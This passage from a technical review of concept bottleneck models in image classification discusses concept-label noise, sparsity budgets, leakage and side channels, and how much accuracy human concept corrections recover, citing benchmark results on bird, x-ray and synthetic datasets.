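|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained head solves the task in every row. It can use any scores that together identify the object, even if the "red" detector responds to something other than red. With Grounding DINO's labels, the oracle head barely beats the 2.8% expected from guessing, although concept accuracy is 85%. Grounding DINO seldom recognised these shapes and textures, but "absent" is usually the correct answer, as with the bird attributes.

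The second row of the table illustrates covariate shift, in which the meaning of a concept stays the same but the images change. A detector that learned "striped" from abstract patterns may fail on a small striped square. Schmalwasser and colleagues bound the resulting error using a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that move between kinds of data:

$$\text{error on the task} \le \text{error on the concept images} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{D} + \text{small terms}$$

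The divergence D̂ measures how different the two sets of images are. To estimate it, one trains a classifier to tell the sets apart and computes 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. The divergence ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5), to 2, when it makes no errors. On Elements, these estimates had a correlation above 0.9 with the detectors' actual errors. The method needs no concept labels for the task images, so it is practical for developers who borrowed a concept dataset because they had no labels of their own.

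The other failure comes from systematic label errors. Random mistakes largely cancel out in training, as the row with 25% noise shows. But if a vision-language model labels every picture of water "boat", the concept layer learns to detect water under the label "boat". Schmalwasser and colleagues measure this by how strongly the errors correlate with the numbers in the embedding.

That correlation alone is a poor guide. Grounding DINO had the lowest average, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues call it the preferred labeller under this criterion. Yet its labels produced the 4% result. Under their own theory, the size of the errors also matters, and measuring it requires true concept labels, which developers of post-hoc CBMs usually lack.

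### A budget of concepts per class

A linear head generally needs many concepts per class to rebuild a probe from arbitrary directions, so one remedy is to limit how many it can use. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_C}{C}$$

C is the number of classes, n₁ is the number of concepts with a nonzero weight for the first class, n₂ is the number for the second, and so on. To reach a target average such as 5, training begins with a penalty strong enough to remove nearly every weight, which is then relaxed step by step. The smallest remaining weights are then deleted until the average number of concepts per class equals the target.

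At an NEC of 5, a typical class is scored using only five concept directions. Five random directions chosen in advance would capture only 5/2,048, or about 0.24%, of the squared length of a probe's weights. The head does better because it can pick the best five from thousands, and because some directions in the embedding matter far more than others. The table compares VLG-CBM and Label-free CBM with an untrained, random concept layer, all at an NEC of 5. "CLIP" means CLIP's own ResNet-50.

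| Dataset and backbone | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, VLG-CBM leads the random layer by 31.7 points. Averaged over budgets from 5 to 30, the lead shrinks to 12.0 points, because random directions benefit much more from extra weights. A small budget therefore makes it easier to tell a trained concept layer from a random one.

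The last row, which uses the ResNet-18 backbone, is an exception. There, a random layer identifies 68.91% of the birds from about five numbers per species and beats Label-free CBM by 15.4 points. This backbone had already learned to classify the same 200 species, so its embedding probably separates them well enough that a few arbitrary directions can distinguish them. How much a five-concept limit constrains the model depends on the backbone, so an accuracy at a given NEC means little without a random layer's accuracy on the same backbone for comparison.

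A budget also does not restrict what the few remaining scores contain. For example, a score that detects the class itself needs only one weight. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, VLG-CBM still leaks label information because its concept labels depend on the class of the image.

Sparse heads also help the person reading the explanation. Papers often display the five largest contributions to a prediction even if the head uses hundreds. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained on CUB and deleted all but the five largest weights for each species. This changed 49.21% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81.40% of LaBo's, but only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's, which they had trained at an NEC of 5. So for the first two models, a list of five concepts often omits concepts that decided the prediction.

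Zhao and colleagues object that controlling NEC means changing how a model is trained and tuning it further. Their alternative, concept-efficient accuracy, can be computed for any finished model:

$$\mathrm{CEA} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{(\log_k m)^{\beta}}$$

Here m is the number of concepts in the vocabulary, and k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could give every class a different code, which is 10 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The paper sets β to 0.25, so DN-CBM, with 73.1% accuracy and 8,192 concepts, scores 73.1 / 3.91^0.25, or 52.0. The penalty is very mild, since doubling a vocabulary from 4,096 to 8,192 concepts lowers the score by about 2%. It doesn't jump when the vocabulary exceeds the size of the embedding, which is where a linear layer can stop constraining anything. The measure also doesn't account for how many concepts each class uses.

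A model can also limit the concepts it uses for each image instead of each class. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025) describes a model that uses as few as 1.4% of its available concepts for a given input and remains linear in the ones it keeps. The selection step deserves as much scrutiny as the scores because the choice of concepts can itself reveal the class.

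### How a bottleneck can have zero loss

Wang, Popel and Sulam (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss*, use this algebra deliberately. Their method, CBM-zero, converts an existing black box into a CBM without changing any of its predictions. It fits an invertible map M from the network's last hidden layer to a space of concepts. If h is the hidden vector and W the network's final layer, then

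$$W h = (W M^{-1})(M h)$$

The first bracket contains the weights of the new linear head, and the second contains the concept scores. If there are more concepts than hidden units, the inverse that undid W_c replaces M⁻¹. If the map is invertible, the accuracy gap is zero by construction.

That requires at least as many concepts as hidden units, which is easy when the hidden layer is small. In *CBM-zero*, the code repository by JasmineZhen218, most of the black boxes are two-layer networks on top of a fixed CLIP encoder, and their file names indicate 64 or 256 hidden units. CUB has 312 annotated attributes, so even a human-made list is long enough for either size.

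The concept layer in CBM-zero therefore constrains only the explanation, not the predictions. An invertible map whose outputs were labeled with random strings would preserve the predictions just as well. The explanation depends on how closely each direction in M matches its name. The code bases this match on CLIP's scores, with extra weight on high ones, and can drop concepts that it fails to detect.

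Wang and colleagues report better accuracy than other CBMs and comparable explainability. The accuracy is that of the original black box and would be the same with any concept names, so only the explainability result is evidence about the concepts. Someone who has to explain a deployed network without altering it may still want this method, because it explains the network in use rather than a less accurate substitute.

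## Accuracy that does not come from the named concepts

In the four-bird example, crows and ravens had the same three concepts, so no head that received the true concepts could exceed 75% accuracy. A trained CBM can exceed such a limit through leakage, where the concept scores contain label information beyond what the named concepts express, or through a side channel, a path from the image to the label that bypasses the scores. Both can shrink the accuracy gap without making the named concepts more informative.

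### A species in the second decimal place

Suppose the concept encoder scores "black feathers" at 0.91 for every crow and 0.93 for every raven. Both scores are right, since both birds are black, and both round to 1. A linear head can still separate the two species by making the raven's sum exceed the crow's by

$$100 \times \text{score} - 92$$

This difference is −1 for crows and +1 for ravens, so the highest possible accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. The explanation will list "black feathers" as a reason for "raven", but the prediction depends on a difference of 0.02 between two equally black birds.

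Espinosa Zarlenga calls this task leakage and defines it as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the score carries more information about the label than the true concept does. If a photograph is equally likely to show a crow or a raven, the true value of "black feathers" carries no information about which bird it shows, but the score carries one bit. In inter-concept leakage, the score carries extra information about another concept, for example by being slightly higher for birds with wedge-shaped tails. Researchers can only estimate these quantities for real scores, which are continuous. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) therefore uses synthetic data, where the experimenter controls how much the label depends on information beyond the concepts.

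In a model with a side channel, the designer gives the head an extra number computed from the image. Training can make that number 0 for crows and 1 for ravens, so the head can tell them apart even when the "black feathers" score is exactly 1 for both.

Measuring concept accuracy does not reveal either problem. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that a score can predict its concept and still encode other information. The paper proposes a training penalty on that extra information.

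### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee x-ray models with a single concept each. One finding says little about the severity grade, so these models should have been poor. The table shows root mean squared errors, where lower is better, and its last row gives the head the true findings:

| Model | One finding, range over the ten | All ten findings |
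|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True findings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one finding is almost as accurate as one with all ten, so its single score must contain information about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues did not find this problem with sequential training, where the label cannot influence the encoder. Yet in all ten cases, their sequential models matched the true finding or beat it by up to 0.09.

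Leakage can occur without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. A head that received the encoder's concept probabilities still told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The encoder's confidence that a digit is not a 4 varies with the digit's shape.

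Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows that a small accuracy gap can be misleading. They drew points in a plane from three groups, used the groups as concepts, and chose labels that cut across them. Predicting the labels from the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy, while an end-to-end network reached 99.3%. A sequential CBM reached 95.9%, only 3.4 points below the end-to-end network, because its encoder had passed on the positions of the points almost unchanged. When they mapped the concept scores into the range from 0 to 1, the CBM's accuracy fell to 89.5%, although the concepts were the same.

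Missing concepts make leakage worse. In a third experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the CBM had concepts for only two of them. Those two concepts allow 75% accuracy at best, since the third number decides the label in half the cases. The joint CBM exceeded 90%, and each of its two scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled neuron for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the neuron did not reliably learn that concept.

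Rounding concept scores to yes or no removes only some of the leakage. One set of 100 concepts was defined by random boundaries between digit images, so the concepts had no meaning, like those in the random-word bottlenecks. The head still reached 78.3% accuracy from their true yes-or-no values, compared with 92.4% from graded scores.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez examined why a head predicts labels better when it learns from predicted probabilities instead of true concepts. They found that this gain comes with lower concept accuracy and a reduced ability for users to correct concepts. One cause they gave for the gain is an insufficient concept set.

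### Concept embedding models

Some designers add a side channel deliberately, to recover the accuracy that an insufficient concept set costs. The best-known design comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector as well as a score:

1. From the backbone's output, two small layers compute two vectors for concept i: c⁺ᵢ for "present" and c⁻ᵢ for "absent".
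2. A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs the probability pᵢ that the concept is present. This is the score a user sees.
3. The model mixes the vectors in proportion to the score:

$$\hat{c}_i = p_i\, c_i^{+} + (1 - p_i)\, c_i^{-}$$

4. The head receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts, joined end to end, and predicts the label.

With 112 bird concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the head receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. Both vectors depend on the image, so they can differ between two birds with identical scores. For "black feathers", the "present" vector might be (1.0, 0.2) for crows and (1.0, 0.9) for ravens. A user sees a score of 1 for both species, but the head separates them by the second number.

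On a synthetic task, embeddings improved accuracy by up to 45 points over ordinary CBMs. On a CelebA task with 256 classes and only six concepts, the CEM beat a network without concepts by 5 points. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argued that all of the information still flows through the concepts, because the concept labels help train the whole vector, but their own plots suggest otherwise. The vectors for "has white wings" form two clear groups, one for birds with white wings and one for the rest, and within each group the birds cluster by species. They took this clustering as a sign of richer meaning, but it is also information about the species label that the score for white wings does not show.

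### Residual connections

A residual connection is a simpler side channel. In one version, used in hybrid post-hoc CBMs, it works as follows:

1. The head turns the concept scores into one sum per class, as usual.
2. A second predictor computes another number for each class directly from the image embedding.
3. The model adds the two and picks the class with the highest total.

If the concepts give crows and ravens 2.0 points each, the second predictor can add half a point to the correct class. It can correct any error the concept part makes, whether the cause is a missing concept, a wrongly predicted concept, or a head that is too simple. If nothing limits the second predictor, it can do the whole classification itself.

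A hybrid CBM instead appends unlabelled numbers to the concept scores, and a single head predicts the label from all of them. These numbers can improve accuracy even when the concepts determine the label. For the rule "a dog or a car, but not both", one extra number can represent "dog without car" and another "car without dog", so a linear head only has to add the two.

### How much a model relies on its side channel

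Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat all these designs as versions of one model. One part predicts the concepts c from the image x, another computes the side channel z, and a third predicts the label y from both:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,\,z} p(c \mid x)\; p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, z)$$

Their framework also covers the rule-based models DCR and CMR, with CMR's rule selector as its side channel.

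To switch the side channel off, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image. The concepts are then the only part of the prediction that depends on the image. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of N test images on which the prediction stays the same:

$$\mathrm{SIS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,y_i^{\text{with}} = y_i^{\text{without}}\,\big]$$

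If 600 of 1,000 predictions survive, the SIS is 60%. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this example, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

A model with a readable head can still get a low score. Suppose a linear head puts all its weight on one side-channel number that encodes the class. A reader can see the weights but can't tell from them why the model chose the class.

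Debot and Marra tested five designs on CelebA, where the concepts do not determine the label, and on adding two handwritten digits, where they do. They rounded the concept scores so that leakage in the decimals could not affect the results. Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS on both tasks, even though those with neural network heads could have solved the digit task from the concepts alone. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using a side channel it does not need.

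Debot and Marra then added a training penalty on the difference between predictions with and without the side channel. On the digit task, the models with neural network heads reached high accuracy without relying on the side channel. Models limited to a linear rule could reach high accuracy or high SIS, but not both. CMR could in principle have represented the task with its rules but failed to learn them. It became nearly perfect on both measures after Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree. On CelebA, reducing reliance on the side channel generally lowered accuracy, but the initial reductions could have little effect. The most accurate linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. In its head for judging whether a person is young, much of the weight moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

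The SIS is an imperfect measure. If a model predicts "no" for 90% of images both with and without its side channel, the two sets of predictions would agree 82% of the time by chance. For most models trained without the penalty, switching off the side channel meant replacing its values with their average over the training images. The head may never have received such an input in training, so some predictions could have changed because the input was unfamiliar rather than because the model relied on the side channel.

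### An audit of the bird benchmark

CUB is the standard test for CBMs, and many models exceed 70% accuracy on it. Saralajew and colleagues asked how much of that accuracy the concepts can explain. They compared the two sets of concept labels that researchers use, the original annotations of each photograph and Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels for each species.

The crowdworkers' annotations match the class-level concept labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on only 84% when the crowdworker was certain. They differ where the bird's pose hides the concept, where the bird differs from most of its species, for instance because of its sex, or where the crowdworker made a mistake. An encoder that reported exactly what the crowdworkers saw would therefore score about 82% against the class-level labels. CBMs score about 95%, which they can only do by predicting concepts that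 are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

The true per-image concepts supported a species accuracy of 37.5%. Saralajew and colleagues treat this figure as a reference point rather than an upper limit, because the labels are noisy and a photograph can contain finer evidence than a yes-or-no label.

To look for side channels, they trained a linear classifier on each finished model's concept scores and compared its accuracy with the model's own. All figures are species accuracies in percent, and the gap is in percentage points:

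| Concept labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | From its scores | From rounded scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | CEM | 76.91 | 69.68 | 69.54 | 7.23 |
| Class | Joint CBM | 72.64 | 69.03 | 68.45 | 3.61 |
| Image | CEM | 67.52 | 52.21 | 38.76 | 15.31 |
| Image | Joint CBM | 58.20 | 57.16 | 52.06 | 1.04 |

A classifier given only the CEM's concept scores was less accurate than the CEM itself, by 7.2 points with class labels and 15.3 points with image labels. The same kind of classifier recovered almost all of the CEM's accuracy from its embeddings, so the embeddings contain the information missing from the scores. The joint CBM predicts only from its scores, so its gap of 3.61 points suggests how much error this method can introduce. The 15.3-point gap is therefore stronger evidence of a side channel than the 7.2-point gap.

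With class labels, the scores alone give almost 70% accuracy even after rounding, so most of the accuracy above 37.5% comes from the scores. Class labels make this more likely because an encoder can predict all 112 of them by recognising the species.

### Where the species information comes from

Saralajew and colleagues next varied the encoder's design. The most important factor was the receptive field, the area of the image that each feature can depend on. A ResNet-50 feature can depend on most of the photograph, while a BagNet-33 feature depends only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The encoders below learned only from the class-level concept labels, and a linear classifier then predicted the species from their scores:

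| Backbone | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 76.2% | 16% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores comes from outside the local patch. But some of the drop must occur because small patches also make genuine concepts harder to detect, especially shapes and patterns. Saralajew and colleagues also point out that BagNet-33's 43% is close to the 37.5% that the true annotations support. That comparison is loose, because the 43% comes from class labels and the 37.5% from image labels. With image labels, the BagNet-33 scores supported only 25%.

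Joint training raised the species accuracy of the BagNet-33 scores from 43% to 55% and lowered their concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Margeloiu and colleagues had described this effect.

### Whether the scores depend on the right part of the bird

Margeloiu and colleagues had already produced heat maps in which "wing pattern" responded to the whole bird and "leg colour" did not respond to the leg. Independent training did not prevent this. But they warned that such maps might not suit concept models. A BagNet avoids this problem because each score comes from one known patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could compare that patch with the marked positions of body parts in CUB.

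With class labels, the patch was close to the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The encoder often predicted the colour of a belly or wing from the head, which distinguishes species well. With image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. A small receptive field limits how much of the bird a score can depend on, but the labels affect which part the encoder uses.

The last test blurred the body part that a concept describes, which should lower the concept's score. The CEM's scores fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the drop from blurring a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user watching the scores would see almost no change and could not tell why the prediction had changed. In the BagNet-33 model, scores fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, although blurring the head had far more effect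 than blurring other parts.

Saralajew and colleagues attach several caveats. Their results concern one dataset and 112 concepts, and a single crowdworker labeled each image. They did not test every combination of design choices, and changing the backbone may alter more than the receptive field. The CEM and the BagNet models used different image cropping and score scales, so the blurring results are comparable only within each model. The position test covered only concepts the model had correctly reported as present. They argue that researchers should find the source of the additional accuracy before attributing it to the concepts, but they do not claim that all of it is illegitimate.

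### Changing one attribute of a bird

A more direct test is to change a single attribute and see whether the model's score for it changes accordingly. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built for this purpose from 38,400 synthetic photographs, such as one of a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when given such a request. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that could plausibly have a yellow crown, and kept the two similar in the early steps so that the yellow crown carried over to the blue jay. They used a vision-language model to select the best 50 of 500 pictures for each combination of species and attribute, and people then checked samples.

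The table shows how often each model detected the new attribute and how often it correctly reported the old one as absent. The last column is ordinary concept accuracy on CUB. All figures are in percent:

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute absent | CUB concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
| Joint CBM | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| Independent CBM, image labels | 32.8 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
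| One CBM per concept | 0.39 | 100.0 | 79.4 |
| CEM | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

No concept model detected the new attribute even half the time. Bader and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but 50% is the chance level only for a model that predicts "present" as often as "absent". The models trained separately for each concept predicted "absent" almost every time. The ordinary independent CBM missed the new attribute in 59% of the pictures but still predicted the old one in 48%, so a general bias toward "absent" cannot explain its errors. Despite 96.7% concept accuracy on CUB, it often predicted attributes typical of the species instead of those in the picture.

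Training on image labels helped the model stop predicting the old attribute but did not help it detect the new one. Larger pretrained models had similar problems. EVA-CLIP, a version of CLIP, picked the right attribute from its group 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. Synthetic pictures may cause errors unrelated to the changed attribute, so the exact figures may not apply to real photographs of unusual birds.

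### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on CEMs, argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept lists rarely determine the label, and user studies suggest that people dislike giving up accuracy for interpretability, so the remaining label information has to reach the head somehow. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, which apply after splitting the representation of each concept into a part C̄ᵢ that stands for the concept and a remainder Rᵢ:

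$$\begin{aligned} \text{sufficiency:}\quad & I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C) \\ \text{localization:}\quad & I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}) \end{aligned}$$

Here R is all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means every concept except the i-th. Sufficiency requires the remainders to hold all the label information in the image that the true concepts lack, such as whether a black bird is a crow or a raven. Localization requires the part that stands for "black feathers" to add as much information about the label as the true concept would. If the remainder already contained the feather colour, that part would add nothing, and the head could predict the label just as well without it.

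The conditions do not guarantee that the head uses the concepts, so training matters too. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that directly encourages sufficiency by penalizing the model for mispredicting the label when the true concept values replace the predicted ones. No practical method enforces localization, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow, because using the supplied concept values is simpler for a network than encoding the same information again elsewhere. As evidence, an ordinary network trained with this term but no concept loss developed neurons that predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

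The main example is a hybrid CBM for CUB with 22 concept scores and 500 unlabelled numbers. It reached 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for an independent CBM with the same 22 concepts, and predicted the concepts about equally well. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's linear head. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average, almost as many as the 4.45 shared by two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points. Without the added loss term, they shared only 2.01.

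This is good evidence that a model with a side channel can still use its concepts, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its predictions. The hybrid's advantage of almost 26 points comes with 500 unnamed numbers, and many small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Debot and Marra's score would measure how much the hybrid depends on those numbers by switching them off. They note that a model can respond well to corrections while still depending heavily on its side channel.

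Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, no model can fully explain its predictions, so a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model. But the scores in an independent CBM with yes-or-no scores do fully explain its predictions, because the head receives nothing else. The model makes mistakes because those scores don't fully determine the true label. The choice between models depends on whether a user mainly needs correct answers or needs to know everything that went into them.

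The definition of benign leakage also does not restrict what the additional information can be. In Koh and colleagues' experiment with shuffled backgrounds, a remainder that encoded the background would count towards sufficiency on the training images but fail on the test images. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

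## Correcting concepts by hand and the accuracy it recovers

A CBM has lower accuracy but lets a person correct a concept and see the label update. How much accuracy this recovers depends on how developers trained the head, what the concept scores contain, and whether the person is right.

### One correction, step by step

Suppose a crow with ruffled feathers stands in glare, and an encoder with yes-or-no outputs reports a crest but no red or black feathers. With the invented weights for cardinals, crows and blue jays, the head computes:

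| Concepts marked as present | Cardinal | Crow | Blue jay | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 | blue jay |
| Crest, black feathers | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | blue jay |
| Black feathers | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | crow |

Adding the black feathers is right but doesn't change the label. The user must also remove the crest.

If the head takes raw scores as input, no single number means "present". For their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's scores on the training images for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Suppose the raw scores are −3 for red feathers, −0.5 for black feathers and 1 for a crest. The blue jay then scores 7.75 and the crow 3.5, so the model predicts blue jay. Whether correcting black feathers to "present" changes that label depends on the concept's 95th percentile, which the user never sees. If it is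 3, the crow scores 14 and the blue jay 9.5, so the label changes to crow. If it is only 1, the blue jay scores 8.5 and the crow 8, so the label stays the same.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) hid the concept scores from users and gave them a switch for each concept instead. The scores run from −1 to 1. Clicking a concept at −0.5 sets it to 1, and clicking it again restores −0.5. A user who agrees with a weak detection of 0.1 cannot strengthen it.

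### Simulated corrections on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues simulated a person who always knows the true concept value. For the knee x-rays, they used held-out data to choose one order for correcting the findings and applied it to every patient. Two corrections reduced the root mean squared error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The CBMs had already matched the standard network without corrections, so after two their error was much lower than the standard network's.

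For the birds, each correction covered a group of related concepts, so one answer about wing colour settled "red wing", "black wing" and the rest. The simulated person corrected only visible parts, in random order, so many answers were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. A large gain required correcting several groups. Partial correction eventually raised accuracy well above the standard model's, but Koh and colleagues plot this result without stating how many groups it took to match that model. They call the bird results optimistic because the experiment assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

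On the x-rays, independent training gave slightly worse predictions than sequential or joint training before any corrections, but the best ones once all ten findings were corrected. Corrections supply true concepts, and only the independent head was trained on those.

Joint training can even make corrections harmful. When Koh and colleagues lowered the weight on the concept loss to 0.01 for the x-rays, replacing the predicted findings with the true ones slightly increased the error. For the birds, they trained a joint model whose head took probabilities instead of raw scores. Its error without corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% using raw scores, but corrections helped it more. For reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain, corrections on the x-rays helped a linear head less than a three-layer one, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand.

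### Robots with a known rule

Real datasets make it hard to tell whether a correction fails because of the model or the concept labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (*Measuring What Matters*, 2026) therefore generated pictures of two fictional types of robot, Glorps and Drents. A known rule determines each robot's type by adding points for features such as a round head or pointy feet and subtracting points for knees. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the concept encoder can detect knees no better than chance. An end-to-end network reaches 88% accuracy.

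To decide what a person should check, Skirzyński and colleagues estimate how likely the answers are to change the prediction:

$$\mathrm{resp}(S) = \sum_a p(a \mid S)\;\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}^{a} \ne \hat{y}\big]$$

Here S is a set of concepts, a is a possible set of answers, p(a | S) is the probability the encoder assigns to those answers, and ŷᵃ is the prediction they would produce. If the encoder gives knees a 50% chance and one of the two answers would change the label, the value is 0.5. The person checks a robot only if the highest value exceeds 0.2.

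The table shows a CBM with the seven concepts from the labelling rule that it could use. The simulated expert is right 80% of the time on every concept, and the language model is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Figures are accuracies in percent:

| Who corrects | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect corrector | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Simulated expert | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
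| Language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |

A single perfect correction recovers nearly all the accuracy available. With an expert making the corrections, accuracy also peaks after one and then falls, presumably because the encoder is right more than 80% of the time about plainly visible parts. With one correction from the expert, the CBM barely beats the end-to-end network.

The language model is also right about 80% of the time overall, but only half the time about knees, the concept that most often needs correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues replaced only its answers on knees with the expert's, accuracy after one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. When they replaced the expert's answers on knees with the language model's, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.0%. A corrector's average accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on the concepts the encoder gets wrong.

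### When a needed concept is missing

In practice, developers don't know the rule. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated this by replacing the concept "pointy or flat feet" with the six specific foot types in the training pictures. The test pictures contain ten types, so 40% of the robots have feet that match none of the six concepts, and correcting the concepts can't reveal whether those feet are pointy. Even with every concept corrected, the CBM classifies only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

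Three other architectures give the label predictor information from the image beyond the listed concepts, which could in principle make up for the missing one. The results below use perfect corrections:

| Model | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 85.8 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 86.1 | 84.7 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
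| Energy-based CBM | 74.0 | 72.5 | 74.5 | 84.3 |

The CEM only draws level with the end-to-end network's 88%, and the others stay below it. Each has a different problem:

- **The CEM** does encode the missing foot shape. A classifier trained on its embeddings of robots with unseen foot types recovered the shape with 99% accuracy. But classifiers trained on the familiar types reached only 30% to 90% on the unseen ones, so the CEM's own label predictor, which also learned from familiar types, makes little use of the information.
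- **The probabilistic CBM** represents each concept as a distribution over vectors. A correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned one for "present" or "absent". For a concept the encoder can't detect, these two are nearly identical, so the correction discards image information and adds almost nothing.
- **The energy-based CBM** uses one encoding of the image for both concepts and label. Learning the incomplete concepts makes that encoding worse, and the model was 8 points more accurate without them. It also switches from the image to the concepts at the first correction, which can lower accuracy until the person has corrected enough of them.

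### When a true correction produces a wrong label

Correcting a score can also make a right prediction wrong when the score carries species cues. Suppose the head predicts "raven" instead of "crow" when 100 times the "black feathers" score, minus 92, is positive. If a user looks at a crow, sees black feathers and raises the score from 0.91 to 1, the result goes from −1 to 8 and the prediction changes from "crow" to "raven". The user is right about the feathers, but the correction erases the small difference in score that the head used to tell the two species apart.

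Skirzyński and colleagues tested for this by "correcting" models with their own answers, rounded to yes or no, which leaves each concept's stated value unchanged. In a Label-free CBM whose robot concepts CLIP had labelled, this lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 11.3 points, while correcting with the true answers lowered it by 14.7, so most of the damage came from overwriting the scores. CBMs trained on true concept labels lost no accuracy in the same test.

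The same problem appeared in real photographs. On Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion images with seven concepts annotated by clinicians, a CBM trained on the clinicians' labels and a Label-free CBM started with almost equal accuracy, at 69.0% and 69.7%. Correcting up to five concepts raised the first to 83.8% and lowered the second to 60.2%. On 25 bird species from CUB, correcting every concept lowered a Label-free CBM from 84.8% to 44.5% and raised a CBM trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. The bird figures come from a single training run. A model can respond well to corrections and still be the worse choice, since the uncorrected Label-free CBM was 14 points more accurate on the birds than the fully corrected CBM trained on human annotations.

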